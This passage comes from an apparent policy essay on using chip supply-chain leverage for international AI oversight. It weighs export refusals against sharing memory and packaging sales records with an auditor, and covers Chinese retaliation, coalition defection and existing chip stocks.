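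Recent events support the first part of Leicht's argument. The Dutch government is defending ASML's right to sell to China, even though its most powerful ally wants tighter limits. It is hard to imagine the same government blocking machine sales to factories that make chips for American companies. Leicht's claim that trying does damage has less support, since he relies mostly on his own reading of the political mood. More than 30 countries, including several close American allies, have backed the Call for Control, so many governments evidently do not think asking for international oversight is embarrassing.

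Leicht says that countries with a strong position in the chip supply chain have "real leverage", but that using it would be "economically suicidal". He thinks they might still use it if AI left them desperate enough.

### Retaliation and defection

China has shown how it might retaliate. In 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips in the Netherlands, partly because of American pressure. According to CSIS, China's response disrupted supply chains so badly that Honda had to shut down production in Mexico. Nexperia's chips are much easier to make than accelerators, so a country can do serious harm without controlling the most advanced technology.

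The United States could do more damage, because most of the main suppliers rely on it for defence. Taiwan buys American weapons to deter a Chinese invasion, so a Taiwanese government that cut off American companies to make AI safer would risk its own survival. South Korea and Japan host tens of thousands of American troops. The Netherlands is a NATO member and in 2026 joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply chains. Tom's Hardware's *US secures Netherlands for Pax Silica alliance* warns that members may exchange dependence on Beijing for oversight from Washington.

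Defection would affect this coalition differently from an oil embargo, in which any producer can replace another's oil. An accelerator needs every step in the chain, so ASML or TSMC could cause a severe shortage alone, even if all the other suppliers kept selling. But if only one company stopped selling, the United States would know which government to pressure, and each member would prefer someone else to take that risk. Memory is more vulnerable to defection because it has three suppliers. If only Samsung stopped selling, SK Hynix and Micron would compete for its customers. If both Korean companies stopped, Micron could replace only a small part of their output at first, but it could charge far more for what it sold.

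Refusing supply broadly could also weaken the rules that suppliers already follow. SIPRI argues that unilateral and coercive export controls threaten the international export control regimes and the legitimacy of export controls in general. A coalition that imposed penalties only for breaches it had defined beforehand would be easier to defend than one that appeared to be protecting its members' companies.

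### Substitution and the chips that already exist

Refusing to supply a country encourages it to make its own chips, and China has already started. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) reports that the Chinese company SMIC makes near-frontier chips without EUV machines by printing each layer in several passes with DUV machines. The process costs an estimated 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's, and as few as 20 per cent of the chips work. China still depends on foreign equipment. According to CSIS, its own lithography machines meet only about 1 per cent of its needs. ASML's finance chief says that tighter limits would make Chinese companies develop their own tools faster. He has an interest in saying so, but CSIS makes the same argument.

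If the coalition refused to supply both the United States and China, the United States would probably suffer more at first, because American developers rely on TSMC and Korean memory, while China has spent years preparing to do without them. Washington would therefore see the policy as helping China, even if the coalition didn't intend that. Foreign sales records would also omit Chinese-made chips, so a chip count would need production data from China.

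Refusal is also limited by how slowly it takes effect. A memory embargo would take about two months to reduce sales of new accelerators, and longer if companies had built up stocks. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, measured at production cost, although some of it was for other products. If ASML stopped selling machines, factories could keep using their existing ones until they needed parts or servicing that only ASML could provide.

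An embargo would not remove the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that already existed by Epoch AI's count. If each matched an H100, together they could perform 10²⁶ operations in less than four hours. A developer with even a small fraction of them could train for years without buying more. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose a census of existing chips, based on chipmakers' records and government registries. They think the census could cover most chips fairly easily, because a few multinational companies own them. Some owners might return chips so that manufacturers could add monitoring features. But a government might make companies under its control falsify their records.

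### Why sharing records is easier

Sharing sales records is much easier for a state than refusing to sell. South Korea could give an auditor records of its companies' 2025 memory sales without stopping any shipments. The companies would risk a leak of commercial secrets, but they would keep their customers and give neither power much reason to punish them. Washington might welcome the records to help find smuggled chips, although it could object if they revealed purchases by its own secret programmes.

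A state can also start without a coalition. Korean records alone would cover about four-fifths of the memory market, and Taiwan's packaging records would let the auditor independently check how many stacks became accelerators. If one country later withdrew, the records it had already shared would still be useful, whereas a shipment it had refused could resume. The first year's balance would be rough because nobody would know exactly how much unsold stock the companies had started with, but the auditor could use its closing figures as the opening figures for the second year.
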